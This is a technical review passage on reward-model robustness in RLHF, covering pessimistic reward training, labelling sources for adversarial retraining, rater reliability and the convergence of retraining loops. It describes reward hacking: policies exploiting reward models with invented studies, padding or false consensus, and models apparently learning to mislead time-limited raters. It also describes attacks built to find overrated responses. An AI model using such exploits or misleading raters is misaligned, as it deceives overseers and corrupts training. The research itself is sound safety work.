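The policy $\pi$ is trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, while the reward model is trained to lower those scores relative to its scores for a fixed reference policy's responses. $\mathcal{L}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on the original preference pairs, and its weight $\beta$, set to 10 in the experiments, keeps the reward model's rankings consistent with the annotators' preferences.

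A training step works as follows:

1. A language model writes 64 responses to a prompt, and the current reward model picks the one it scores highest.
2. The reference policy writes an ordinary response to the same prompt.
3. The reward model takes a gradient step that reduces the difference between the two scores while keeping the loss on a batch of real preference pairs low.

The 64 samples replace a policy that would need retraining after every change to the reward model. Xu and colleagues prove that no best-of-$n$ policy can get a higher reward from the current reward model than one that uses that model to pick the sample, so sampling solves the inner maximization directly.

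PET's objective looks much like APO's. Unlike APO, which assumes that its reference answers are better, PET makes no such assumption about any particular response and uses the preference data to determine how far a score may fall.

Suppose that the highest-scoring responses all cite studies and the reference responses never do. If no preference pair has anything to do with citations, lowering the score of the citing responses by 1 improves PET's objective by 1 without raising the preference loss. The score therefore falls until some other kind of response scores highest. If instead citations separate the two responses in every pair and give the preferred one a lead of 2, cutting the lead to 1 raises the average preference loss from 0.13 to 0.31. At a weight of 10, that adds a penalty of about 1.9, which is more than the gain of 1, so the score stays where it is. Neither result requires anyone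 to judge whether the citations are real.

The example also shows how pessimism can go too far. If citations mattered in only a tenth of the pairs, the cost would be about 0.19. PET would then lower the score for citations even though annotators consistently preferred them.

### Training with and without the KL penalty

If the reward model is already pessimistic, the policy shouldn't need a KL penalty to protect it. Xu and colleagues tested this by training policies to summarize Reddit posts. The policies and reward models were versions of Pythia-1b, an old open model with about a billion parameters. A larger language model judged how often a policy's summary was better than one written by a person. The table gives this win rate in percent, followed by the KL divergence from the reference policy.

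| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | KL | Win rate without KL penalty | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2 | 9.2 | 7.2 | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0 | 11.6 | 40.8 | 114.0 |

Without the KL penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model collapsed, but the one trained on the pessimistic reward model still wrote good summaries, even though it moved far from the reference policy. Distance alone therefore doesn't ruin a policy. Adding the KL penalty to the pessimistic reward made the result worse, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign of too much caution.

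The gain over standard practice is much smaller. An ordinary reward model with a KL penalty reached 40.2 percent, almost the same as PET's 40.8. In direct comparisons over two runs, the judge preferred PET's summaries to the standard method's 57.2 percent of the time, and to those from direct preference optimization (DPO) only 51.2 percent of the time. PET did better at continuing film reviews in a positive tone, a task where the experimenters knew the true reward. It averaged 96.1 against the standard method's 92.0, though its two runs differed by several points. The experiments show that pessimism can replace the KL penalty in a small model, but they are weaker evidence that it produces a better policy.

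### What pessimism guarantees

PET's theory builds on *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed a similar objective that also contains a KL penalty. The goal was to find the policy that does best under the least favourable reward function, chosen by an adversary that is penalised more the worse the function fits the preference data.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the idea with three responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The data contains a single preference pair, in which $a$ is preferred to $b$. DPO's loss then depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of $b$ and $a$. Giving $b$ zero probability minimizes the loss no matter how the remaining probability is split between $a$ and $c$, so the policy may write $c$, the worst response, half the time. An adversary can give $c$ a very low reward without contradicting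 the data, so a policy trained for the worst case writes $a$. In practice, Liu and colleagues get a similar effect by adding a term to DPO's loss that rewards imitation of the preferred responses.

Their theorem compares the resulting policy $\hat\pi$ with any other policy $\pi$. With $J$ for the expected true reward and $N$ for the number of preference pairs, it states that with high probability

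$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{c\,(C_\pi^2+1)+\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]}{\sqrt N}$$

Quadrupling the number of pairs halves the bound. The constant $c$ grows with the range of the rewards and the variety of reward functions the model can represent. Xu and colleagues prove a version of the bound for PET without the KL term.

The guarantee depends on the coverage coefficient $C_\pi$, which compares how wrong a reward function can be about the responses of $\pi$ with how wrong it is on the labelled pairs. If some reward function fits every pair perfectly but misjudges $\pi$, the coefficient is infinite. This happens for a policy that always writes $c$, because no pair contains $c$. The theorem therefore guarantees a policy about as good as the best one that the data cover. If $c$ had been the best of the three responses, the method would still have avoided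 it, and the theorem would still hold.

The theorem also assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward and that annotators choose according to that reward. If annotators prefer padded answers, padding counts as part of the true reward, and pessimism preserves that preference like any other that the data support well.

The bound's numerical value is too loose to be useful. With rewards between 0 and 3, 100,000 pairs, a coverage coefficient of 1, 95 percent confidence and no KL term, the bound would be 2.98, almost the entire range, even if the model could represent only one reward function. Developers can use the theorem to see in which direction more data and better coverage change the result, but they can't use it to certify a language model.

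The experimental results are also inconclusive. GPT-4 rated the 2024 method's responses above DPO's in 56 and 54 percent of comparisons for two models with about 7 billion parameters, based on 150 prompts each. When Xu and colleagues tested the method on their summarization task, its win rate was 34.0 percent, below DPO's 38.8 percent.

### Good responses that are new

A pessimistic reward model can't distinguish a new exploit from a new kind of good answer, since the data support neither. Caution, a method from Yu and colleagues, has this problem. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical responses. The network predicts poorly on unusual responses, and caution subtracts the prediction error from the reward, so it penalizes unusual responses whether they are exploits or good answers. Like ARA, caution uses the reward model's activations, but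 it needs no examples of exploits.

On school maths problems, a 3-billion-parameter model wrote 512 answers to each question. Picking the answer with the highest reward gave 71.5 percent accuracy, down from a peak of 79.3 percent with fewer answers. Combining the reward with caution, a preference for familiar answers, gave 81.1 percent. On a harder set of reasoning problems, accuracy was 1.7 percent with the reward alone, 11.0 percent with the reward and caution combined, and 22.1 percent with familiarity alone.

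Familiarity helped here because typical answers were more often right, but it doesn't measure quality. In one example, a long wrong answer to a laundry question ranked near the top of 1,000 answers by reward and 996th with caution. Yu and colleagues say it was unfamiliar because it lacked an answer line that the instructions required. A correct answer without that line might have dropped just as far in the ranking.

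In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) argue that pessimism should apply to regret instead of reward. Regret is how much less reward a policy earns than the best available policy under the same reward function. Suppose a familiar response is certainly worth 1, while a new one may be worth 0.8 or 3. The familiar response has the better worst-case reward, 1 compared with 0.8. But the new response has the lower worst-case regret, because choosing it gives up at most 0.2, while choosing the familiar one could give up 2.

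They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy without a KL penalty and scored it with a separate reward model as the gold reward. These are the highest gold rewards that four of the methods reached, measured as improvements over the starting policy:

| Method | Peak gold reward |
|---|---|
| Pessimism about reward | 0.79 |
| Ordinary training (PPO) | 1.20 |
| Ordinary training (GRPO, a variant of PPO) | 1.27 |
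| Pessimism about regret | 1.43 |

Blanchet, who helped make this criticism of worst-case reward, also worked on the 2024 analysis. The criticism doesn't apply directly to PET. The pessimistic method in this comparison allows the same total error for every prompt and ignores which responses the preference data support. Judging by the peak also favors ordinary training, because developers who can't see the gold reward don't know when to stop.

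Pessimism about regret is a better way to handle a new response, but it can't show whether the response is good. A label would, and pessimism could limit the damage until the label arrives. Liu and colleagues suggest combining their method with rounds of new preference data, but leave that to future work.

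## Who decides that a highly scored output is bad

Every exploit added to the retraining data needs a label, and the reward model learns these labels even when they are wrong.

People can label the outputs, but they are slow. The attacker that Liang and colleagues built for ARES produced 4,000 cases in nine hours. A person who spent ten minutes on each would need 667 hours, or about 17 working weeks. Bukharin and colleagues cite the cost of annotation as a reason to build their training pairs automatically, as do Pathmanathan and Huang.

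Cost is a weaker reason than it looks, though. Adv-RM adds only about 1,000 pairs to the training data. At ten minutes each, one person could label them in a month, and Meta collected more than a million comparisons for Llama 2. Getting the labels right is harder. Reward models are right more often than not, so a high score is some evidence that a response is good. Every response the search finds has a high score, and the labeller has to pick out the bad ones despite that evidence.

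| Source of the label | What it assumes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between reward models | Responses with very different scores are bad | The models share a fault, or the response is good but unusual |
| A language model as judge | The judge can see the fault that the reward model missed | The same exploit fools both |
| A rule-based verifier | The program recognizes every correct answer | Correct answers in unusual formats, and tasks with no reference answer |
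| Construction | The way of producing a response guarantees its quality | The response turns out better or worse than intended |
| People | Raters can find the fault in the time they have | Wrong responses that sound right |

### What a wrong label does

Suppose a user wants to write a letter of condolence and mentions that the dead man was a famously terrible driver. One draft is built around an affectionate joke about his driving, and the family would love it. Condolence letters in the training data rarely contain jokes, so the scores for this draft differ widely, with 1.8 from the target reward model and −1.8 from a second reward model. The target model gives 0.6 to a letter made of stock phrases.

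Adv-RM measures disagreement as the target's score minus about ten times the second model's score. Here the result is 19.8, which would exceed the cut-off of about 18 in the earlier example. The loop therefore adds a pair with the stock letter marked as preferred and the better letter as rejected.

With the wrong label, the Bradley-Terry loss on this pair is 1.46 and its gradient with respect to each score has a size of 0.77, compared with 0.26 and 0.23 for the correct label. The wrong label therefore changes the reward model more than three times as strongly. Exploits are good training data because they produce a large loss, but a wrong label can produce one too.

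*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) interprets this signal in the opposite way. It trains a reward model for reasoning steps and revises labels that strongly conflict with the model's predictions, because after a filter has removed most of the bad labels, a strong conflict is more likely to come from a remaining bad label than from a model error. A retraining loop instead treats the label as right and the model as wrong. Which assumption holds depends on how often the labels are wrong, so developers need to measure that.

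Wrong labels can also be harder to notice than missed exploits. The policy learns to use a missed exploit more often, which gives the next search a better chance of finding it. But if the loop marks a good kind of response as bad, the policy stops writing it, and nobody gets another chance to correct the label.

### Disagreement between reward models

Bukharin and colleagues tested how well disagreement between the two reward models tracks the quality of a response, as scored by a gold model. The correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.05 for ordinary responses from the starting model and −0.70 for the attacker's responses. The target's scores were similar in the two sets, so they can't explain the difference.

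Squaring these correlations shows that disagreement accounts for about half of the variation in gold score for the attacker's responses and almost none for ordinary ones. Part of this difference is expected, because the attacker's responses reach much higher disagreement, and a correlation shows up more clearly over a wide range. Very strong disagreement is still good evidence that a response is bad, but weak disagreement means little.

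Developers can therefore use disagreement to label many of the outputs an attacker finds, but they still need annotators to relabel the policy's ordinary outputs. Bukharin and colleagues also conclude that subtracting disagreement from the reward during policy training may add noise.

Training the attacker on disagreement also risks giving it a high reward for good responses that the second model underrates, such as the letter with the joke, because the second model's score has about ten times the weight. This apparently happened rarely in the controlled experiment, where the gold model scored the attacker's responses far below average.

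The method also still misses faults that all the reward models share, such as a preference for padding learned from the same annotators.

### Asking another language model

Bukharin and colleagues had no gold model to consult when they attacked three large public reward models, so they used human and model judges. Four annotators compared 50 pairs of responses for each attack method without knowing which method had produced them, and could declare a tie. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B compared responses to 128 prompts. They judged each pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if it was the same both times.

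The table gives the percentage of attacks that each judge confirmed by preferring the response the reward model had scored lower. The rows for TextFooler, the synonym attack, allow a comparison.

| Reward model under attack | Attack | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | Adv-RM | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Skywork 27B | TextFooler | 20 | 56 | 2 |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | Adv-RM | 83 | 71 | 24 |
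| Llama-Nemotron 70B | TextFooler | 13 | 27 | 1 |
| Nemotron 340B | Adv-RM | 79 | 76 | 82 |
| Nemotron 340B | TextFooler | 18 | 38 | 2 |

The judges agreed about Adv-RM's attacks on Skywork and disagreed most about those on Llama-Nemotron 70B. Given standard errors of four to five points, the 12-point gap between people and DeepSeek-R1 could be chance, but the 59-point gap between people and Llama 405B could not. Using Llama 405B to choose the training pairs would have discarded at least roughly 70 percent of the exploits that people confirmed.

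The rule about both orders probably accounts for some of this gap, because an attack counts as unconfirmed if the judge's verdict changes with the order of the responses. But the same rule applied to the attacks on Nemotron 340B, and Llama 405B confirmed 82 percent of those. The gap may also arise because Llama 405B and Llama-Nemotron 70B, which come from the same model family, miss the same faults, but the experiment doesn't test this.

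DeepSeek-R1 erred in the opposite direction, confirming 56 percent of the synonym attacks on Skywork, compared with 20 percent for people. As a labeller, it would have marked as exploits many responses that people considered no worse than the alternative.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) offers some evidence about why model judges fail. In its experiments, a model tried to repair corrupted responses with or without user feedback. Judges were 15.5 percentage points less accurate on cases that the model could repair only with feedback than on cases it could repair alone. Models therefore seem to have trouble judging responses whose faults they can't find and fix themselves. If so, a copy of the policy would be a poor labeller, because it would be least reliable on the faults that the policy doesn't recognize.

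A model judge also becomes less reliable when another model trains against its verdicts. In their EvoSafety paper, *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker's reward from a safety evaluator kept rising while its prompts lost the intent of the task, which they attribute to overfitting to the evaluator. The attacker targeted a language model rather than a reward model, but the same thing can happen whenever a single judge both rewards the attacker and labels what it finds. A separate judge that the attacker never trains against would at least reveal the problem.

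### Checking against a reference answer

A confident tone can't affect a rule-based verifier's verdict, but the verifier makes one kind of mistake much more often than the other. Hong and colleagues tested the program Math-Verify on 1,098 answers to maths problems and compared it with Qwen3-4B, a small language model.

| Verifier | Answers accepted | Of these, correct | Answers rejected | Of these, correct |
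|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 360 | 345 | 738 | 204 |
| Qwen3-4B | 601 | 543 | 497 | 6 |

The answers Math-Verify accepted were correct 96 percent of the time (its precision), but it accepted only 345 of the 549 correct answers, a recall of 63 percent.

Cooper takes its preferred responses from the accepted answers, but a loop that labels exploits has to rely on rejections, and 28 percent of Math-Verify's rejections were wrong. The error rate is likely to be higher among answers with high scores. If the reward model gave high scores to 90 percent of correct answers and 10 percent of wrong ones, the 738 rejected answers would include about 184 correct ones and 53 wrong ones with high scores. If the loop marked all of these as exploits, 78 percent of the labels would be wrong. A smaller share would be wrong once the policy had learned a real exploit and used it often, but the earlier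 labels would already have begun to damage the reward model.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based verifiers reject more correct answers as policies get stronger. Model-based verifiers were more accurate on fixed tests but easier to hack during training. The paper recommends combining the two where rules alone miss too many correct answers.

Hong and colleagues labeled the data for their initial reward model with Math-Verify and Qwen3-4B, and kept an answer only if both gave it the same label. This left 58,700 of about 65,000 answers. The filter probably made the labels more accurate, but the discarded tenth contained the answers that were hardest to check, and a policy may find exploits among such answers.

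All these checks need a reference. The program in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* needs a full worked solution, because it compares individual steps. It could also mark as wrong a valid step that follows a different route from the reference.

### Labels that follow from how a response was made

In REFORM, Pathmanathan and Huang infer a response's class, preferred or rejected, from which of their two policies wrote it.

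This assumption is reasonable on average, but it can fail for individual responses. The search makes failure more likely because it steers the reversed policy towards high scores. If the reward model is mostly right, some of the reversed policy's high-scoring responses will be good.

Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 rated how well the new responses kept their class, but only to evaluate the method. The filter for the training data checks whether the reward model misranked a response, not whether the response kept its class. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest that annotators could label the responses in another round.

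The original labels can also limit what the reward model learns from the new pairs. In one published example, a user asks how to obtain and share someone's personal data illegally. Both original responses explain how, and the reward model gives the preferred one 3.4. The reversed policy adds a third response that also explains how but has many misspellings, and the reward model gives it 6.0. The new pair marks the better-spelled response as preferred. Training on this pair should lower the score of the misspelled response, but it also raises the score of the preferred one, which is harmful too. Because the pair contains no refusal, it can't teach the reward model that refusing would be better.

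Tamber and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that inserting an unrelated sentence never improves a response, whether the original was good, bad or harmful. Labels based on this assumption are hard to get wrong, but they cover only faults that an edit can introduce. If a policy writes an answer around an invented study, for example, there is no clean original to compare it with.

### How reliable people are

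Human judgement is usually the standard for the other sources, but raters can also approve bad responses. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often raters did this before and after a model went through RLHF. They hired 35 people to check answers about long passages, with three minutes per answer, and ten students to check computer programs, with ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

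RLHF barely improved the models' correctness, but raters approved more of the wrong outputs:

| Task and reward during training | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests that the raters wrote. The raters seemed to be trying at least as hard, since they spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF than on those written before it.

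These were 2023 models with about 7 billion parameters. Later work raised serious doubts about their training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions lacked the information needed to answer them. The reward model didn't see the passages, so it could reward a persuasive argument but couldn't check it.

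When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, with no sign of reward hacking. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human raters. When they used the newer model with the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance but reward hacking still did not appear, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result.

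The 2024 experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It is better evidence of what happens when raters with little time check a model that was trained to sound right but couldn't learn what is right. An attacker is in much the same position, since its reward depends on scores rather than truth. The human verdicts on Adv-RM's attacks don't show how well people would judge wrong answers that sound right, because the flaws in those attacks, such as repeated prompts, gibberish and missing punctuation, are easy to see.

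More time would probably help, but raters also need good criteria. In *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced annotators judged 100 cases using rubrics, which are checklists of what a good response should contain. They were 92 percent accurate with rubrics written by people and 61 percent accurate with rubrics generated by a model. Gemini's accuracy fell from 83 to 54 percent with the same change. The study was small, but it suggests that human labels can lose much of their benefit when raters apply a model's checklist.

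### How much human labelling a loop needs

Adv-RM, REFORM and Cooper differ in their search methods, tasks and models as well as their labels, so comparing their results can't show how much human labelling a retraining loop needs. A more direct test would have every source label the same responses, all found by one attacker, and compare those labels with the judgments of experts who had reference material and no time limit. The responses would have to include convincing errors as well as gibberish.

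Researchers could then retrain several reward models on the same pairs, with experts labelling none, a tenth, half or all of them and an automatic source labelling the rest. They would train a policy against each reward model and have people who took no part in the labelling compare the results. If expert labels on a tenth of the pairs worked as well as expert labels on all of them, developers could leave most of the labelling to the automatic source. If the policies kept improving with more expert labels, the automatic labels would be limiting the gains from retraining.

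Developers can check their own labels without waiting for this experiment. If about 17 percent of the labels are wrong, as the human verdicts on Llama-Nemotron 70B would imply for unchecked pairs, a random sample of about 220 pairs would estimate the error rate to within five percentage points. At ten minutes per pair, that takes about 36 hours. Reading the sample would also show whether the errors follow a pattern. Scattered errors may partly cancel out, but if most of the wrongly rejected responses are condolence letters with a joke in them, the reward model will learn to score such letters low.

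## Whether the loop converges and how many rounds help

Even with reliable labels, developers have to decide when to stop. Each round costs a search, a batch of labels and a new reward model, so the natural rule is to continue until the loop converges. But convergence can mean three things:

- Attack failure: the attacker no longer finds responses that the reward model overrates.
- Stability: another round would leave the reward model and the policy as they are.
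- Soundness: the proxy and the gold reward rank every response that the policy can reach in the same order.

Developers want the loop to be sound, because the response with the highest proxy reward is then also the best one. They can only observe whether attacks fail and whether the loop is stable, and both can be true of a loop that isn't sound.

The loop can converge on a reward model that still favors padding. Suppose annotators slightly preferred long answers, although users would rather have short ones, and the loop has fixed every other fault. Adv-RM's attacker misses faults that both of its reward models share, so it finds nothing. With no new pairs to add, retraining produces the same reward model again, and the next policy will pad its answers.

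A reward model that gives every response the same score has no exploits, but it is useless for training.

In the min-max form of the problem, an attacker searches one set of responses, and a policy in training can reach another. A failed attack implies that the reward model is sound only if the attacker's set contains the policy's, the search is thorough enough to find the worst pair in it, and the labels are right. The reward model can also be sound when an attack succeeds. For example, the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found would not affect a policy that can never write it.

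### How a loop can cycle

The simplest way for a loop to go on forever is for the reward model to lose its earlier corrections. Suppose again that the question is about freezing cooked rice, and that there are two exploits, citing invented studies and falsely claiming that "leading nutritionists agree". The search always returns the highest-scoring response, and the labels are always right. Each round trains a new reward model from the same checkpoint, and training on a pair lowers the bad answer's score to 0 without affecting anything else.

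| Reward model | Honest answer | Invented studies | False consensus | The search finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | Invented studies |
| Newest pairs only, round 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.5 | False consensus |
| Newest pairs only, round 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 | Invented studies |
| Newest pairs only, round 3 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.5 | False consensus |
| All pairs so far, round 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.5 | False consensus |
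| All pairs so far, round 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

If each round retrains on only the newest pairs, the second round brings back the invented studies, and the loop keeps alternating between the two exploits. Each round looks like a success because it fixes the fault that the last search found. Retraining on all the pairs ends the loop after two rounds.

Real forgetting is less complete than this. In the four-round simulation by Wolf and colleagues, reward models trained on only the newest data still improved, probably because each batch contained many kinds of response. Designers still guard against cycles, which is why ARA keeps a replay buffer of old exploits.

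*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same concern in a loop, RRI, that repairs rubrics rather than a trained reward model. A language model writes tasks with scoring rubrics, an adversary tries to game each rubric, and another component keeps rewriting the instructions for drafting new ones. To prevent oscillation, that component's prompt requires it to pick a third alternative if the history shows that two have already been tried.

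Pooling prevents cycles, but the loop can still take many rounds. If each search finds one kind of exploit and each repair fixes only that kind, 500 kinds take 500 rounds. The loop is faster only if each repair fixes many kinds at once.

### A best case with at most ten rounds

The halving algorithm, a standard result from learning theory, shows how fast the loop could converge under ideal conditions. Suppose there are 1,024 candidate reward functions, one of which ranks all responses correctly. The candidates vote on which of two responses is better, and the majority decides. The search looks for a pair on which the majority is wrong, and a labeller gives the right answer. This eliminates every candidate that voted with the majority.

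A wrong majority contains at least half of the remaining candidates, so successive rounds leave at most 512, 256, and then 128. After ten rounds only one candidate remains, and it must be the correct one because no correct label can remove it. In general, $N$ candidates need at most $\log_2 N$ rounds.

The bound depends on three conditions, and a real loop strains all of them.

*Correct labels.* One wrong label can permanently remove the correct candidate. Human verdicts on one of Adv-RM's targets suggest that 17 percent of unchecked pairs are labeled wrong. At that rate, ten independent labels would all be right only 16 percent of the time.

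*The true ordering is among the candidates.* If it isn't, the labels may eventually remove every candidate. The bound also depends on the number of candidates. A reward model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters has $2^{128\text{ billion}}$ possible settings, so the bound is 128 billion rounds.

A loop that trains one reward model to fit all the labels so far uses only one of the remaining candidates. A new error may rule out only that candidate, so the bound rises from 10 rounds, with a majority vote of the remaining candidates, to 1,023. But there may be no set of scores that matches the majority's preferences. If three candidates rank the responses $a, b, c$ as $abc$, $bca$ and $cab$, two of the three prefer $a$ to $b$, two prefer $b$ to $c$, and two prefer $c$ to $a$. A reward model that returns one number per response can't reproduce this cycle.

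The bound also counts only rounds in which the search finds an error. If an attacker gives up after three rounds, up to 128 candidates may remain, most of which could be wrong about something. Still, the example shows why a few rounds can help a lot when each correction generalizes, and why bad labels do more damage than a slow search.

### When the training data depend on the reward model

The halving bound assumes that the set of possible errors is fixed. In iterated RLHF, that set can change, because each reward model shapes the policy that generates the next reward model's training data. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced a theory of this kind of feedback, called performative prediction, and studied when repeated retraining converges.

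Write $\theta_t$ for the reward model's parameters in round $t$ and $D(\theta_t)$ for the distribution of the labelled data that result from using it. Retraining picks the parameters that minimize the expected loss $\ell$ on those data:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

A stable point $\theta^*$ is a reward model that retraining on its own data would leave unchanged. The condition for reaching it involves three constants. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ is how far the data can move when the parameters move by one unit. The smoothness $L$ limits how quickly the gradient of the loss can change. The strong convexity $\gamma$ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards in every direction. Then

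$$\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta^*\| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon L}{\gamma}\,\|\theta_t-\theta^*\|$$

and the loop converges if $\varepsilon L/\gamma$ is below 1. At 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to the stable point by a factor of at least 1,024.

A reward model with one parameter illustrates both sides of this limit. Let $\theta$ be the score it gives for citing studies, and suppose each round of retraining makes $\theta$ equal to the average rating that annotators give to citations. A higher score makes the policy invent more studies, which lowers that rating. If the rating is $1-0.5\,\theta$, retraining from $\theta=0$ gives 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and so on, and settles at two thirds. If the policy reacts four times as strongly and the rating is $1-2\,\theta$, the sequence is 0, 1, −1, 3, −5, and the errors grow as each reward model overcorrects the last one.

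Pooling also helps here. If each reward model learns the average rating across all rounds so far, the second sequence becomes 0, 1, 0, 1/3, 1/3 and stays at 1/3, because old data dampen each correction.

Strong policy optimization pushes $\varepsilon$ up. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best possible policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\; e^{(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))/\beta}$$

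With $\beta$ at 0.1, widening the gap between two scores by 0.2 makes the favoured response about 7 times as frequent relative to the other. With $\beta$ at 0.0001, the weight that Wolf and colleagues used, widening the gap by only 0.001 changes the ratio by a factor of 22,000. Training stops long before the policy reaches this optimum, so the real sensitivity is lower, but a small change in the reward model still shifts the next batch of data further when developers optimize harder.

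Meanwhile $\gamma$ is close to zero. The Bradley-Terry loss has a curvature of 0.25 when two responses have equal scores and 0.007 when the scores differ by 5. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the loss, and the loss isn't convex in a neural network's parameters. The condition therefore fails for practical reward models, so this theory doesn't guarantee that the loop converges, though it still may. The simulation by Wolf and colleagues improved over four rounds with an almost negligible KL penalty.

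*Performative Learning Theory* (2026) studies two complications that also arise in RLHF. First, developers retrain on a sample instead of the whole distribution, so a reward model may keep shifting a little even near a stable point. Second, the next distribution may depend on the previous one as well as on the model, as it does when each round continues from the last policy. Restarting from the original policy removes that dependence, which fits the better results Wolf and colleagues got from restarting.

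However, a stable point need not be a good one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that stable models can be far from optimal, even when judged by their own loss on the data that results from deploying them. For a reward model, even a low loss doesn't guarantee a good policy, because the loss measures how well the model predicts labels on what the policy writes. The loss can be low when the policy always writes the same mediocre answer, since the labels for that answer are easy to predict.

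### APRM's convergence theorem

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* makes a stronger claim about convergence for APRM, a method in which an attacker learns to insert errors into maths solutions while a reward model learns to detect them. According to its theorem, the two players approach a unique equilibrium at a linear rate, meaning the bound on their distance from it shrinks by a fixed factor with each step. At an equilibrium, neither player can improve its payoff by changing only its own strategy.

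The argument starts by adding a KL penalty and an entropy bonus to each player's payoff. These make the payoff strongly concave in the player's own strategy, so there is exactly one best reply to any fixed opponent. From this the paper infers that the game is strongly monotone. Known results then guarantee linear convergence for optimistic gradient descent-ascent, an update rule that uses the previous gradient to dampen oscillations:

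$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \eta\,\big(2F(z_t) - F(z_{t-1})\big)$$

Here $z$ contains both players' strategies, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $F(z)$ lists the gradient of each player's payoff with respect to its own strategy, with the sign reversed. Strong monotonicity requires a constant $\mu>0$ such that, for any two points $z$ and $z'$,

$$\langle F(z)-F(z'),\; z-z'\rangle \;\ge\; \mu\,\|z-z'\|^2$$

The inference from concavity to monotonicity is wrong. Suppose one player chooses $x$ and the other chooses $y$, with payoffs

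$$u_1 = -\tfrac{x^2}{2}+3xy, \qquad u_2 = -\tfrac{y^2}{2}+3xy$$

Each payoff is strongly concave in the player's own variable, and $F = (x-3y,\; y-3x)$. The value of $F$ is $(-2,-2)$ at $(1,1)$ and zero at $(0,0)$. The left side of the condition is then $-2-2=-4$, but the condition requires a positive value.

The update rule also fails to converge to the only equilibrium, $(0,0)$, where the best replies $x=3y$ and $y=3x$ intersect. If both players start at 0.01 with a learning rate of 0.1, their distance from the equilibrium soon grows by about 24 percent per step, and both reach roughly 0.7 after 20 steps. Limiting both variables to the range from −1 to 1 would stop the growth but create two more equilibria, at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$.

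If the second player's payoff contained $-3xy$ instead, the cross terms would cancel, as they do in a zero-sum game, and concavity would be enough. But APRM's game is not zero-sum, and the paper stresses this as a difference from earlier adversarial training.

So the question is whether APRM's own payoffs happen to satisfy the condition. A small version of the game is enough to check. The attacker writes a particular wrong step with probability $p$ and a particular correct step otherwise. The reward model accepts the wrong step with probability $a$ and the correct one with probability $b$. The published payoffs give

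$$u_{\text{attacker}} = pa-(1-p), \qquad u_{\text{reward model}} = p(1-2a)+(1-p)(2b-1)$$

Without regularization, the left side of the condition is $\Delta p\,(\Delta a + 2\Delta b)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two points. This is negative whenever $p$ rises while $a$ and $b$ fall. To outweigh it, regularization has to give every strategy a curvature above $\sqrt5/2$, or about 1.12. APRM sets both of its coefficients to 0.01, which gives a curvature of only 0.08 when the probabilities are near one half, so the coefficients would have to be about 14 times as large.

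The conclusion might still hold for this small game. The two players have opposing incentives on wrong steps, and the verdict doesn't affect the attacker on correct steps. If distances in $p$, $a$ and $b$ are weighted by 2, 1 and 0.01, the conflicting terms almost vanish, and APRM's weak regularization is enough. No such weights exist for the game with $3xy$, where both players gain when $x$ and $y$ grow together. This argument may lead to a corrected proof, but it isn't in the published one.

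Neural networks are a bigger obstacle because the payoffs are concave in the players' probabilities but generally not in the network weights, which are what training adjusts. The proof also needs gradients that change at a bounded rate, but the gradient of entropy grows without limit as a probability approaches zero. The researchers acknowledge much of this in a footnote, writing that an equilibrium may not correspond to any setting of the weights, that gradient training may not find it, and that they do not claim to be able to find it.

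Reaching the equilibrium would not guarantee a reliable reward model. In the small game, a wrong step always earns the attacker at least 0 and a correct one earns −1, so at equilibrium the attacker writes almost only wrong steps. The reward model's payoff then hardly depends on how it judges correct steps, and it could reject them all. APRM avoids this in practice by taking half of the reward model's training examples from reference solutions, which the game in the theorem doesn't include.

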